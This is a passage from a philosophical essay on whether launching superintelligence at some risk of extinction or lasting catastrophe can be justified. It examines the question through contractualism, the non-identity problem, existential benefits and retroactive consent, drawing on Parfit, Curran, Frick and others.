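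Suikkanen uses this to defend the risky vaccine from an ex post point of view. A child who receives the risky vaccine and dies can complain about her death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. A child who receives the safe vaccine can complain about her paralysed leg and about having faced a 100% risk of paralysis. If risks count for enough, the second child's combined complaint is stronger.

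The risks would have to count for a lot. Suppose we measure a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. On Rüger's scale, a child who dies loses 8 and faced a risk of 0.008, while a child with a paralysed leg loses 2 and faced a risk of 2. For the second child to have the stronger complaint, a unit of risk must count just over three times as much as a unit of actual harm. But then someone shot at point-blank range would have a stronger complaint about the danger than about being killed. Suikkanen suggests that such a shooting may be very slightly worse than a fatal game of Russian roulette, but this weighting would make it much worse. Another way of measuring risk might avoid the problem, but he doesn't settle on one.

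He regards this flexibility as an advantage, since some version of his view will fit whatever someone believes about such cases. It also means that we can't use the compromise to decide whether to accept the frontier AI gamble until we settle how much weight to give the risk.

### When everyone shares the same fate

Extinction is like Gas because everyone alive at the time dies, so nobody dies for the sake of others who survive to enjoy the benefits. In Gas, the person who turns out worst off has the same tiny chance of death as any particular Californian, so ex ante and ex post contractualism give the same answer. Steuwer concludes that even an ex post contractualist who forbids Wheel should allow Gas.

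The complaint that some people lose so that others can gain is therefore much weaker against a risk of extinction than against the risky vaccine. It still has some force if extinction comes decades after the launch, because people who die of old age before then get the benefits and escape the disaster. Each person can also object to the size of the risk, even if everyone shares it. If the chance of extinction is 20%, her complaint is a fifth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and only a large enough benefit to her can answer it.

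It is still odd to treat a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians as less serious than the certainty of killing one, when the expected number of deaths is the same. Frick and Steuwer accept that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that reasons based on very large numbers of lives can sometimes override it.

The harm from a lasting catastrophe may be spread much less evenly. Suppose a life is worth 5 without superintelligence and 10 with it, but there is a 10% chance that the system will serve people well for a century and then reduce the value of life for everyone born afterwards to 1. People in the first century get 10 for certain. Later people can expect 9.1 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1), so everyone has a better prospect than without the system. An ex ante contractualist would choose the launch over a permanent ban, and an ex post contractualist probably would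 too, because she would discount the victims' complaints by 90%.

If the catastrophe happens, however, its victims can point to people who enjoyed the benefits and never faced the risk. Those people will be dead and unable to compensate them. They could have left money in a trust, but money may be of little use to people living under a system that nobody can remove. A defender therefore can't make the launch acceptable by promising compensation, which is Endörfer's approach to air travel.

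Frick requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to each person when someone takes it. This requirement addresses a different problem and is also less useful here. It is meant to rule out policies such as selecting a few people at random for painful medical experiments, which could improve everyone's prospects beforehand because the experiments might lead to cures. Nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling victim, so the policy fails at that step. If a launch is irreversible, however, there may be no later step at which anyone could stop.

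The comparison changes again if delay is possible. Suppose waiting a century would remove the danger, so that people in the first century get 5 and everyone born later gets 10. Each early person loses 5 by waiting, while each later person gains only 0.9 in expectation. When we compare complaints one at a time, the early people's are stronger on both versions, however many later people there are. To justify waiting, later people would need a further claim, such as a right to a fair share of what earlier generations leave behind.

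### Curran on catastrophic risk

The philosopher Emma Curran finds a similar pattern in attempts to prevent catastrophes. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she asks whether contractualists can accept longtermism, which she defines as the view that in many contexts we ought to do what most improves the prospects of future people.

In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or cure Arthur, who already has the disease. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average. An ex ante contractualist would still cure Arthur, because his complaint against near-certain death is much stronger than anyone's complaint against a 0.005% risk. If the risks are independent, an ex post contractualist can choose the pill, since about 5,000 people will die without it.

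But an asteroid either hits the Earth or misses it, and AI either goes rogue or it doesn't. If the disease worked the same way, either everyone in the group would die or nobody would. Each of the 100 million possible victims would then have a complaint discounted by 99.995%, so an ex post contractualist would cure Arthur too. Curran had already argued in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically generate extremely weak claims on both the ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism, and she concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

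Some readers will take this as a reason to reject contractualism. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's ten million people, and a government can either protect the city or save one sick man. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but Curran's argument seems to favour saving the man. She replies that a large programme against many natural disasters would almost certainly save someone, and an ex post contractualist can count that person's complaint nearly in full. She doubts that the same is true of efforts to prevent catastrophes in the far future, because each makes so little difference. She admits that her reply is weaker for a programme with, say, a 70% chance of saving lives. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) rejects the most popular ex ante and ex post views and argues that preventing a small risk to a great many people should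 sometimes come first.

Curran's result concerns small reductions in risk, so it doesn't show that anyone may impose a large one. Her point about programmes can even count against the frontier AI gamble. Contractualists judge general principles, so a defender of that gamble needs a principle that lets a generation gamble with the lives of everyone who comes later. If every generation took a 10% risk of lasting catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 65% after ten generations and 99.5% after fifty. An ex post contractualist could then count the victims' complaints almost in full. The principle might also be a bad bet for someone in the tenth generation, even if each gamble looked good on its own.

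A defender could propose a narrower principle that covers only superintelligence, arguing that people need to launch it only once. She would then have to explain why later generations could not use the same reasoning to justify some other dangerous technology.

Curran assumes that the number of future people stays the same whatever we do, and she sets the non-identity problem aside. Neither simplification holds for the frontier AI gamble, since extinction would prevent later people from being born and a launch would change which people are born. The vaccine cases are simpler, because the same million children need protection whichever vaccine the authorities choose.

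## Why the winners and losers are different possible people

Parents choosing between two vaccines for their son can compare his prospects under each, because he exists whichever they choose. Anyone who says that the frontier AI gamble is in future people's ex ante interest is likewise comparing a person's life with the gamble to her life without it, but most future people could exist in only one of those two cases.

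### A gamble with four outcomes

Suppose the present generation can either launch superintelligence or never build it. The table gives invented figures for people conceived after the choice. A life worth 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. People in the lasting catastrophe are above 0, so their lives are still worth living. Groups N, S and D are the same size.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Who lives | Welfare of each person |
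|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | Life goes on much as before | Certain | N | 50 |
| Gamble | Success | 70% | S | 100 |
| Gamble | Lasting catastrophe | 20% | D | 10 |
| Gamble | Extinction | 10% | Nobody | None |

If the same people lived in every outcome, the gamble would be worth 72 to each of them, counting extinction as zero (0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0). Without it, each would get 50. An ex ante contractualist could recommend the gamble to each of them, just as Frick recommends the risky vaccine.

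But N, S and D are different people, because a launch would change who is born, much as Parfit's energy policies do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a split-second delay in conception would very probably change the sperm. Within a few years, most newborn babies would therefore probably be people who would not have been born without the launch. The same would be true of their children, who could not exist if either parent had never been born. Parfit (2017) writes in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that such effects spread and, unlike ripples in a pool, do not fade. Eventually no one would be alive who could have lived under both choices.

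S and D diverge in the same way, though perhaps later. A system that will always serve people and one that will eventually dominate them might behave alike for decades. A girl conceived during those decades would exist under either system. She would be far better off under the first, but she has no life in N to compare with either. Once the systems began to behave differently, S and D would soon have no new members in common.

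So no contingent person has a prospect that covers both choices. Someone in S gets 100 or never exists, and someone in D gets 10 or never exists. The 72 is an average over different people's lives.

### What each side loses

Suppose the gamble ends in a lasting catastrophe. A man in D has a hard life under a system that nobody can remove, but his life is worth living and he would never have existed without the gamble. The gamble was not worse for him, so on the narrow person-affecting view it did not wrong him.

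If the gamble succeeds, a woman in S has a splendid life, but she is no better off than she would otherwise have been, because she would not otherwise have existed. Non-identity therefore undermines both the critics' claim that the gamble harms future people and the defenders' claim that it benefits them.

The narrow view still favors the gamble's defender in one respect, because an act that wrongs nobody needs no beneficiaries to be permissible. As far as contingent people are concerned, then, the gamble is allowed. But it would also be allowed with a 1% chance of success and an 89% chance of lasting catastrophe. Anyone who relies on this defense has given up premise 3, that the gamble is good for future people, and can offer people alive today only their own share of the benefits in return for the danger to them.

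Parfit thinks results like this give us decisive reasons to reject the narrow view. He discusses the philosopher David Boonin, who accepts that a reckless energy policy could make the future much worse but denies that choosing it would be wrong if it was worse for nobody. Boonin compares such choices to keeping a fairly small sum of money that could have saved a distant child's life. Most people think giving the money would be better but is not required. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw.

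That is a good reply when the safe option makes no one worse off. It doesn't settle whether to accept the gamble on frontier AI, because refusing would be worse for people now alive whom superintelligence might have saved.

Critics might instead say that the gamble violates the rights of people in D even though it doesn't make them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Woodward's in which a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life but still violates his right not to suffer discrimination. People in D might similarly have a right not to be born under a power they can never remove.

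The usual objection is that this argument implies that too many acts are wrong. If a child has a right not to be born a slave, then an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would act wrongly by having a child, which is hard to believe. But the couple did not create the system that enslaves them, while the generation that launched the AI would have created the conditions in D. If the argument from rights succeeds, non-identity weakens the defender's case more than the critic's, because a right can be violated without making anyone worse off, whereas the defender claims that people would be better off.

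### People who will exist either way

Anyone conceived before the choice is an exception. A five-year-old alive today will exist whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. It could save her from old age, kill her, or leave her to live out her life in a lasting catastrophe. If the figures in the table applied to her, the gamble would offer her 72 against 50. The comparison with surgery holds for her, since she is a particular patient who will eventually fall ill and has parents who can speak for her. The same is true of a baby in the womb, because a launch would not replace him with a different baby.

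Even so, what suits the average living person may not suit a child. Bostrom notes that old and sick people do best with an early launch, while waiting is less risky for the young and healthy. He also considers the view that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On that view, a failed launch could deprive a five-year-old of sixty-five valuable years but take almost nothing of value from her grandparents. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because he thinks extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, problems that superintelligence might cure. But parents who agree with him can still want a later launch for their daughter than the average person would want for himself.

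Whether a person's existence depends on a choice varies with the date of the choice. A boy born in 2030 will exist whatever anyone decides in 2035, but decisions developers make before his conception may affect whether he is born. People who decide later will therefore have different children to consider, but anyone born long after the decision will still be a contingent person.

### A tiny chance of existing under either choice

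The philosopher Melinda Roberts thinks the usual non-identity argument misuses probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that before a choice, nobody can predict exactly when and how any later conception will happen, so a possible person has a minute chance of existing whichever option people choose. If we later find that person living under one option, it is a mistake to conclude that their existence was likely under that option and hopeless under the other.

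If Roberts is right, Harry has a prospect under either choice. Suppose his chance of existing is one in a trillion in any outcome except extinction, and count never existing as zero. The gamble then has an expected value of 72 trillionths for him, and refusing it has an expected value of 50 trillionths. If he ends up in D, he also has a complaint, because he could have lived in N and been better off. Roberts's view would therefore restore both the ex ante argument for the gamble and the complaint against it, which non-identity had removed.

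This argument is ingenious, but it is hard to accept that Harry is a victim of the launch when he would almost certainly never have existed without it. Roberts replies that we should ask how well off he could have been, not only how well off he would have been. A defender who uses her argument must then accept that vast numbers of people who will never exist also had a stake in the launch. The calculation also assigns Harry a welfare of zero in outcomes where he never exists. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think it makes no sense to assign any level of welfare, even zero, to someone who doesn't exist.

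### Whether existence can be a benefit

A defender could object that the people in S would have wonderful lives, and that a wonderful life is surely good for the person who has it.

Parfit agrees, and follows Jeff McMahan in saying that a person who is caused to exist with a life worth living receives an "existential benefit". Many philosophers deny this because they think a benefit has to leave a person better off than she would have been, and a person who never exists isn't badly off. Parfit replies that good things need not be good only by comparison. Friendship, for example, is good for people in itself, not just because it is better than loneliness. Likewise, a woman in S can have a life that is good for her, even though it would not have been worse for her never to have lived.

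He supports this by considering a man called Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. If Sam already existed, filling his life with suffering would clearly be bad for him. Parfit thinks it would be just as bad for him if the same act also brought him into existence. If a wretched life can be bad for Sam without being worse for him than no life, then a happy life could be good for him without being better for him than no life. McMahan (1997), in *Wrongful Life*, draws the same parallel. He also notes that the reason not to create a person like Sam is odd, because if we act on it, there is nobody we have spared.

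People who think that all benefits and harms are comparative face a problem if we change the table so that lives in D are worth −10, which is worse than nothing. The gamble still doesn't leave anyone in D worse off than they would have been, because without it they would not have existed. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a similar case with two possible futures. All future people have excellent lives in one and hellish lives in the other. The two futures contain different future people, and the outcome makes no difference to anyone now alive. We cannot say that the excellent future is better than the hellish one if we accept both that a future can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that existing can never be better or worse for anyone than not existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that anybody would seriously accept both claims.

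John Broome keeps the second claim but gives up the first. He can say that the excellent future is better, but not that it is better for the people in it. He argues that if it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. Jan Narveson had earlier made a related point, that we can't compare a newborn's happiness with his own happiness before he was born.

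Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think Broome's argument contains a mistake. Living can be better for a woman than never living, because she exists and the two states of affairs can be compared with respect to her. If she had never existed, there would have been no one to make the comparison for, so it doesn't follow that never living would have been worse for her. They suggest testing what is better for someone by asking what her guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel of a woman with a good life would prefer that she exist, while Sam's would prefer that he didn't.

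The test is less helpful than it looks, because an angel with someone to look after is already thinking about a particular person. If nobody has been conceived, it is unclear for whose sake the angel could prefer anything. But a defender of the gamble needs only Parfit's weaker claim that a life in S is good for the person who lives it, and the example of Sam supports that claim fairly well.

### What existential benefits do to the table

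If existence cannot benefit anyone, contingent people gain nothing from the 70% chance of success, and the defender can appeal only to people who will exist either way. If existence can be a benefit, each person in S gets a benefit worth 100 and each person in D gets one worth 10. But each person in N would have got a benefit worth 50, and the launch prevents all of them from existing.

Parfit compares such benefits using a wide person-affecting view, on which we compare how good each outcome is for the people in it, even if they are different people. He would say that a lasting catastrophe is bad because it is much less good for the people in D than success would have been for the people in S, or than refusing the gamble would have been for the people in N. Since the three groups are the same size, we can think of each as filling the same number of places. The gamble again does better, with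 an expected benefit of 72 for each place, compared with 50 without it.

The numbers haven't changed, but they no longer support the original argument. For the girl with the heart defect, the chance of a longer life can make up for the danger of surgery because she faces both. The man in D gets nothing from the 70% chance that other people would have lived instead of him. On the wide view, the gamble may make the future better on average, but that doesn't put it in anyone's ex ante interest, which is what premise 3 requires.

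Adding up existential benefits can also make a lasting catastrophe seem better than success if the catastrophe produces more people. Suppose it would produce eleven times as many people, whose lives would be worth 110 in total for every 100 in S. This is a small version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives.

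In his last paper, Parfit suggests asking both how much an outcome benefits people together and how much it benefits each person. A crowded catastrophe would benefit people together more than success would, but it would benefit each person much less. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) point out in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Parfit did not believe this principle could necessarily avoid the Repugnant Conclusion on its own. A defender who relies on existential benefits therefore needs a view about population size as well as a forecast about AI.

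### Whether people who never exist lose anything

Extinction usually involves billions of deaths, which makes it hard to tell whether the absence of later people matters separately. Parfit imagines a case without those deaths, in which we discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when the last of us dies, human history ends.

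On the narrow view, we would have done nothing wrong. Parfit thinks this is deeply mistaken, because the long lives would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would benefit very many future people, given what they might achieve over the next million or billion years. His example resembles the trade-off in Bostrom's models, where people now alive might each gain about 1,400 years of life at some risk that nobody will come after them.

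Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, argues that we cannot wrong people who never exist. As Beard and Kaczmarek present her argument, if we follow a principle that allows us not to create a certain person, that person will never exist to bear any burden, so we owe nobody a justification. Finneron-Burns adds that existence is not one of a person's interests, because people must exist before they can have any interests. She also worries that if possible people had claims to be created, even everyday activities would be wrong, since they too prevent some people from existing.

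She still thinks causing extinction would be wrong, partly because existing people would die early. On her account, the 10% risk in the table counts against the gamble because of the people it might kill, including children born after the launch. She doesn't think it matters in itself that later generations would never be born.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They think a woman who would have a good life and be glad of it has a reason to reject a principle that would prevent her from existing, and that we should count this reason even if we follow the principle and she never exists to give it. To answer the point about interests, they argue that if it can be against someone's interests to be created with a terrible life, it can be in her interests to be created with a good one, because the kind of life matters and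 not existence as such.

They agree that it would be a problem if possible people's claims always outweighed everyone else's. But they argue that a claim to an existential benefit is different from a claim to be better off, so we may give it less weight. They aim to show that contractualism doesn't require anyone to ignore possible people, though they don't expect to persuade a contractualist who is content to ignore them.

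Their reply takes possible people into account, but it is surprisingly hard to use against the frontier AI gamble. Everyone in N would have a claim against the launch, because none of them will exist if it goes ahead. But this is true whether the launch succeeds or kills everyone, so we cannot use their claims to explain why extinction would be worse than success. Everyone in S would miss out on a life worth 100 if the launch ended in extinction, but they would also miss out on it if nobody launched anything. Extinction is so much worse because N's people never live and nobody else benefits in their place. We cannot discover this by asking what any one possible person loses, because it is a fact about the whole outcome.

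On the impersonal view, an empty world is worse than one full of good lives even if no particular person loses. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Someone who shares his opinion could still accept the gamble, since 72 is more than 50, but she has a strong reason to care about when it happens.

Suppose waiting one generation would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% and raise the chance of success from 70% to 75%. Suppose also that there is no background risk and that each outcome of a launch is permanent. Launching now is worth 72 for each place in every generation. Waiting is worth 50 in the first generation and 77 in each later one (0.75 × 100 + 0.2 × 10). Launching now is slightly better over five generations, by 360 to 358. Waiting is better over six, by 435 to 432, and over a thousand, by 76,973 to 72,000.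 If we expect humanity to last a long time, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a generation's delay.

Frick rejects the idea that extinction is bad because of the good lives it prevents. He defends what Broome called the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The way we value road safety is some evidence for this intuition. A driver whose life is saved may have generations of descendants, but nobody counts their welfare when deciding whether to build a crash barrier. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest we leave these descendants out because we know so little about their lives. When we do know something about future people, as with genetic screening that would spare them a disability, we routinely count the effect on them.

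Neutrality also causes a problem if it applies only to good lives. Suppose 1% of the people in N would have lives worth −20. If we count those lives as bad but give no weight to the other 99%, then extinction would be better than N, considering only contingent people. Frick has a separate reason to oppose extinction, because he thinks humanity as a whole has a value of its own. A defender of the gamble who adopts his neutrality without that belief would have a reason to welcome extinction.

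### Counting the winners and ignoring the missing

Many defenders of the gamble might find it convenient to count future people only if the launch succeeds. In that case, people with excellent lives will exist, so they count as beneficiaries. If the launch ends in extinction, the people who would have come later will never exist, so the only victims are those it kills. Each of these claims sounds reasonable on its own.

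We can see the effect of combining them by comparing each outcome with N. Success is a gain of 50 for each place and lasting catastrophe is a loss of 40, but on this position extinction is no loss to contingent people. If the gamble has only a 30% chance of success, with a 10% chance of lasting catastrophe and a 60% chance of extinction, it still has an expected gain of 11 (0.3 × 50 − 0.1 × 40). If we count extinction as a loss of 50, it has an expected loss of 19. The convenient position would therefore favour the launch for the sake of future people, even though the launch would probably prevent any from existing.

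We get a similar result if we use what Voorhoeve (2021), in *Equality for Prospective People*, calls a possible person's conditional expected well-being, which is how good her prospects would be if she came into existence. With the original figures, and if a possible person is equally likely to exist whether S or D comes about, her conditional expected well-being after a launch is 80 (72 ÷ 0.9). It would still be 80 if the risk of extinction were 99%, provided that success remained three and a half times as likely as lasting catastrophe. The measure may be useful for other decisions. *Priority or equality for possible people?* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2016) combines it with how well off people actually end up, but only for choices that do not affect how many people exist, so not for choices that could cause extinction.

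Philosophers have defended a different asymmetry about creating people, which Pummer calls the Procreation Asymmetry in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. On this view, we have a moral requirement not to create miserable people, but no requirement to create happy people just because they would be happy. Narveson's slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Parfit thinks we cannot accept that being created can harm people while denying that it can benefit them, although our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

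Roberts defends the asymmetry by saying that a loss matters morally only in a future where the person who suffers it exists. A miserable child's loss matters because she exists in the future where she is miserable, but the loss to a happy child who is never born doesn't, since she is absent from the future where she misses out. This is a coherent reason to ignore the people who would never be born because of extinction.

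But Roberts's view doesn't help a defender of the gamble. If nobody launches superintelligence, the people in S will miss out on excellent lives, but they will never exist in that future, so Roberts gives their loss no weight either. Her view therefore provides no reason to launch for their sake, though it may still give people in D a complaint. A defender who treats the lives in S as a reason to launch must also treat the lives that extinction would prevent as a reason not to. A defender who ignores both can claim a benefit only for people who will exist whether or not the gamble goes ahead.

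## Whether being glad afterwards amounts to consent

Even if the frontier AI gamble gives contingent people no benefit, a defender can argue that anyone who has a life worth living because of the launch will presumably be glad it went ahead. The defender could then offer this retroactive endorsement in place of the consent that nobody could ask for.

### The man who wrote to The Times

Parfit gives an argument of this kind. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother was fourteen when she had him, and his early years were hard for them both, but his life was now well worth living. He thought it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born.

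Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, uses the letter to test the claim that a mother like the letter writer's violates her child's right to a good start in life. If the letter writer has such a right, he can say that he waives it, which undermines the objection to what his mother did. Parfit compares this to a right to privacy, which a woman doesn't violate by accepting a man's marriage proposal, since he is glad that she accepts. The comparison isn't very close, because the man proposed to her beforehand, while the letter writer never asked to be born.

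Parfit applies the same reasoning to the Risky Policy. In one version, the radiation gives people a disease that has no effects until it kills them at about forty. They would regret dying young, but they wouldn't regret being born, so they wouldn't regret the policy either. He accepts that harming people without asking them can infringe their autonomy if we could have asked. When we can't ask, he thinks we should consider whether they would later regret what we did.

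Parfit uses this argument only to show that rights can't be the whole objection. He still thinks the man's mother should have waited, because she could have given some other child a better start, and he objects to the Risky Policy for a similar reason. He also admits, in discussing a policy of using up natural resources, that we can't assume everyone would react as the letter writer did, so an appeal to rights may still have some force. A defender of the AI gamble can borrow his argument, but Parfit never took it to show that risky policies are acceptable.

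### Rational consent

James Woodward, who devised the example of the airline passenger, objected that people's rights don't all reduce to an interest in being as well off as possible. Parfit replied with the example of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious woman's arm to save her life. She hasn't consented, but we can safely assume she would have, and nobody thinks the surgeon has violated her rights. In Hurley and Weinberg's account of the exchange (*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, 2015), Parfit held that a person's rights depend at least partly on her interests. He thought we could equally assume that people with lives worth living would have consented to their own conception.

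In *On What Matters*, Parfit defends a Consent Principle, on which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. Parfit (2002) explains an earlier version in *What We Could Rationally Will* with an example. An earthquake has trapped you and a stranger called Black in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg.

On his view, people can rationally consent to anything they would have enough reason to choose if they knew all the relevant facts. Those reasons can come from other people's welfare as well as their own, so you could rationally choose either to keep your leg or to let the rescuers save Black. Black is young and can expect a good life, so she could not rationally choose to die to save your leg. Saving Black is therefore the only option you could both rationally consent to, and the rescuers should do it even if you refuse.

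Parfit suggests a stronger test for how we treat people who can't give valid consent at the time. We should try to treat them only in ways they would later endorse, because they would be glad we acted as we did.

The fact that someone could rationally consent to sex can't excuse having sex with them without their actual consent, so Parfit revises the Consent Principle to ask whether people could rationally have given irrevocable consent in advance. Before anaesthetics existed, patients could give such consent to painful surgery because they knew that pain would distort their judgement.

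It is also unclear how to apply the principle to a gamble. If "all the relevant facts" include the outcome, a five-year-old whom the launch will kill could not rationally consent to it, because extinction would leave nobody for whose sake she might accept her death. If the facts include only the odds, we still have to work out whether the odds were good enough for her, and appealing to her consent doesn't help us do that.

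### Glad about it, but still wronged

In Woodward's example, the passenger whom an airline turned away because of his race is presumably glad that he missed the flight, but he can still say that the airline wronged him. Woodward makes the same point about Viktor Frankl, who thought he had gained insights from his time in a concentration camp. The Nazis violated Frankl's rights whether or not he later considered himself better off.

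In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) describe a district attorney who frames an innocent man to further his own career. The man gets the conviction overturned, writes a book about it, and becomes rich and famous. He is delighted with the result and may prefer this life to the one he would have had, but the attorney still treated him unfairly.

Steinbock and McClamrock use the example of the framed man against Feinberg, who discusses a woman who ignores a medical warning and conceives a child with a withered arm. Feinberg thinks she acts wrongly but doesn't wrong her son. If the son said she had wronged him, he would be saying that she had a duty to him not to conceive him, yet he is glad she conceived him. Steinbock and McClamrock reply that this assumes nobody can treat us unfairly by bringing about the outcome we prefer, which is false in the case of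 the framed man.

These cases don't explain why Parfit's surgeon is innocent. Woodward said only that the surgeon, unlike the airline, never violates a right. Hurley and Weinberg try to explain why. They think each of us has claims against other people, such as that they not lie to us or interfere with our bodies, and that these claims hold even when a violation wouldn't leave us worse off. The surgeon respects his patient's claims because he acts on her behalf. If he operated on unconscious people only to practise his technique for profit, he might wrong them even if he saved their lives.

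On this account, consent matters because it can permit an act that would otherwise violate a claim. A neighbour you invite to cross your land isn't trespassing, but one who crosses without asking is, even if he mends your fence on the way. Hurley and Weinberg ask whether retroactive endorsement could work like an invitation, and consider two ways of understanding it.

We may be asking the child to choose, in retrospect, between a damaged life and no life at all. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka discusses a couple who conceive a child only because they have a contract to sell him into slavery. We can suppose that his life is still worth living. The boy might choose slavery over never existing, but Kavka thinks the bargain would still be unfair because he would agree to it only under duress. Hurley and Weinberg compare the choice to a threat: "Your life with a serious disability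 or your life!"

The other possibility is that the child has no choice to make and simply doesn't regret what happened. Hurley and Weinberg think this is closer to what Parfit means. But people who don't regret something because it was good for them are judging their own welfare, without giving up a claim against anyone. Hurley and Weinberg support this with Parfit's view that the young mother's son can be glad to be alive and also agree that it would have been better if she had waited. If his gladness doesn't cancel that criticism of her decision, it is hard to see why it should cancel the complaint that she wronged him.

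### What Parfit's defender can say

The airline did not know that the plane would crash, and the district attorney did not foresee the book. Their victims benefited by luck, whereas a woman who conceives a child with a life worth living knows that he will have one. Hurley and Weinberg describe a case that does not depend on luck, in which a plastic surgeon operates on a sleeping woman and makes her more attractive, as he intended, though he could have woken her and asked. They also imagine someone who redecorates a friend's living room exactly to her taste while she is traveling and can't be reached, though he could have waited until she came home. Nobody can ask a person whether she would like to be conceived, so a defender of Parfit can accept the verdicts in all of these cases.

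The comparison with a threat is also questionable. A robber who demands your money or your life could have left you with both. The fourteen-year-old could not have given her son an easier childhood, so she takes nothing from him that he might otherwise have had. Kavka's couple are different, because once the boy is born they could break the contract and keep him. Selling him therefore leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, and we can condemn the sale without rejecting anything Parfit says about conception.

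A girl born after an AI system is launched may owe her existence to the launch. But if the system is harmful and its operators, who can still switch it off, decide when she is ten to leave it running, she doesn't owe her existence to that decision, so being glad that she was born gives her no reason to forgive it.

Hurley and Weinberg also have to say which claims a future person has. They don't set a standard of care for people who have children, although they say it should consider parents' motives and whether the parents could easily have done better. Their argument shows that being glad afterwards doesn't waive a claim, but critics of the gamble must still show that people in a lasting catastrophe have a claim.

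A defender might also look for a better kind of endorsement than gladness. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent can count even if it comes after the act. Donald VanDeVeer, an earlier critic, had called this idea a "philosophical fiction". But Chwang distinguishes such consent from being glad. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you then learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into the bag. You can be pleased with the outcome and still demand payment for the bag. In Chwang's sense, you consent afterwards only if you don't mind what the prankster did and you give up your right to compensation.

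The man who wrote to *The Times* seems to have done something like this for his mother. Parfit's radiation victims merely do not regret a policy, so they might still demand compensation if anyone were left to pay it. A defender who relies on Chwang has to predict that future people will forgive the launch, which is harder than predicting that they will like being alive.

Pallies, in *Pessimism and Procreation*, offers the defender something weaker than consent. Suppose your father is ill and needs his sleep, but you want company while you watch a meteor shower. Waking him will be worse for him overall, but you know him well enough to be sure he will be glad you did. Pallies thinks his future approval weakens your reason to let him sleep, perhaps enough to make waking him permissible. It wouldn't be enough if waking him would cause terrible suffering, if he would approve only because he misunderstood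 the effects on his health, or if you were merely guessing that he would approve.

This seems right about the father, but you know him, and he is only one person. Pallies cites surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most of whom were at least moderately satisfied with their lives, so parents can reasonably hope that their child will be too. But anyone who launches superintelligence is deciding for billions of people, and can be practically certain that some of them will wish they had never been born. The approval of the others can't weaken these people's complaints.

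### Two launches with the same approval

Suppose a launch can lead only to success or to immediate extinction. Success gives everyone born later a life worth 100, and refusing to launch gives a different group of people lives worth 50. The table compares a launch with a 1% risk of extinction to one with a 90% risk. It shows the average value for each place in the next generation, counting extinction as zero.

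| Risk of extinction | Chance that anyone is born later | Average for each place | Later people who are glad of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | All of them |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | All of them |

On these figures, launching with a 1% risk of extinction is far better than refusing, and launching with a 90% risk is far worse. But everyone born later would approve of the launch in either case, however reckless it was, because extinction would leave nobody to object, and anyone who did exist would have a splendid life that depended on the launch.

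Ordinary medicine has a milder version of this problem. If an operation kills nine patients in ten, the survivors may all be grateful, but the hospital can count the deaths and the families can complain. After extinction, nobody would be left to do either.

Assuming that extinction comes later doesn't help. If it came forty years after the launch, it would kill people conceived since then before they turned forty. They would be in much the same position as Parfit's radiation victims, whose short lives were worth living and who wouldn't have existed without the policy that killed them. On Parfit's test, they wouldn't regret the launch either, whether the risk had been 1% or 90%.

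People already alive at the launch are in a different position because they didn't need it in order to exist. If it kills them, they lose decades of life and have every reason to object, but can no longer do so. If they survive, they may well say they are glad it worked but that nobody had the right to try it. Similarly, a child whose drunk father drives her home safely is glad to be home, but that doesn't mean she approves of his driving drunk. To find out whether survivors approve of the decision itself, we would have to ask them whether the odds were acceptable, and we can judge that without them.

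Refusing to launch would pass the test too. The people born after a refusal would owe their existence to it, and with lives worth 50, they would be glad to be alive. Retroactive endorsement therefore supports whichever choice the present generation makes, as long as the resulting lives are worth living, so it can't be a reason to prefer one choice to the other.

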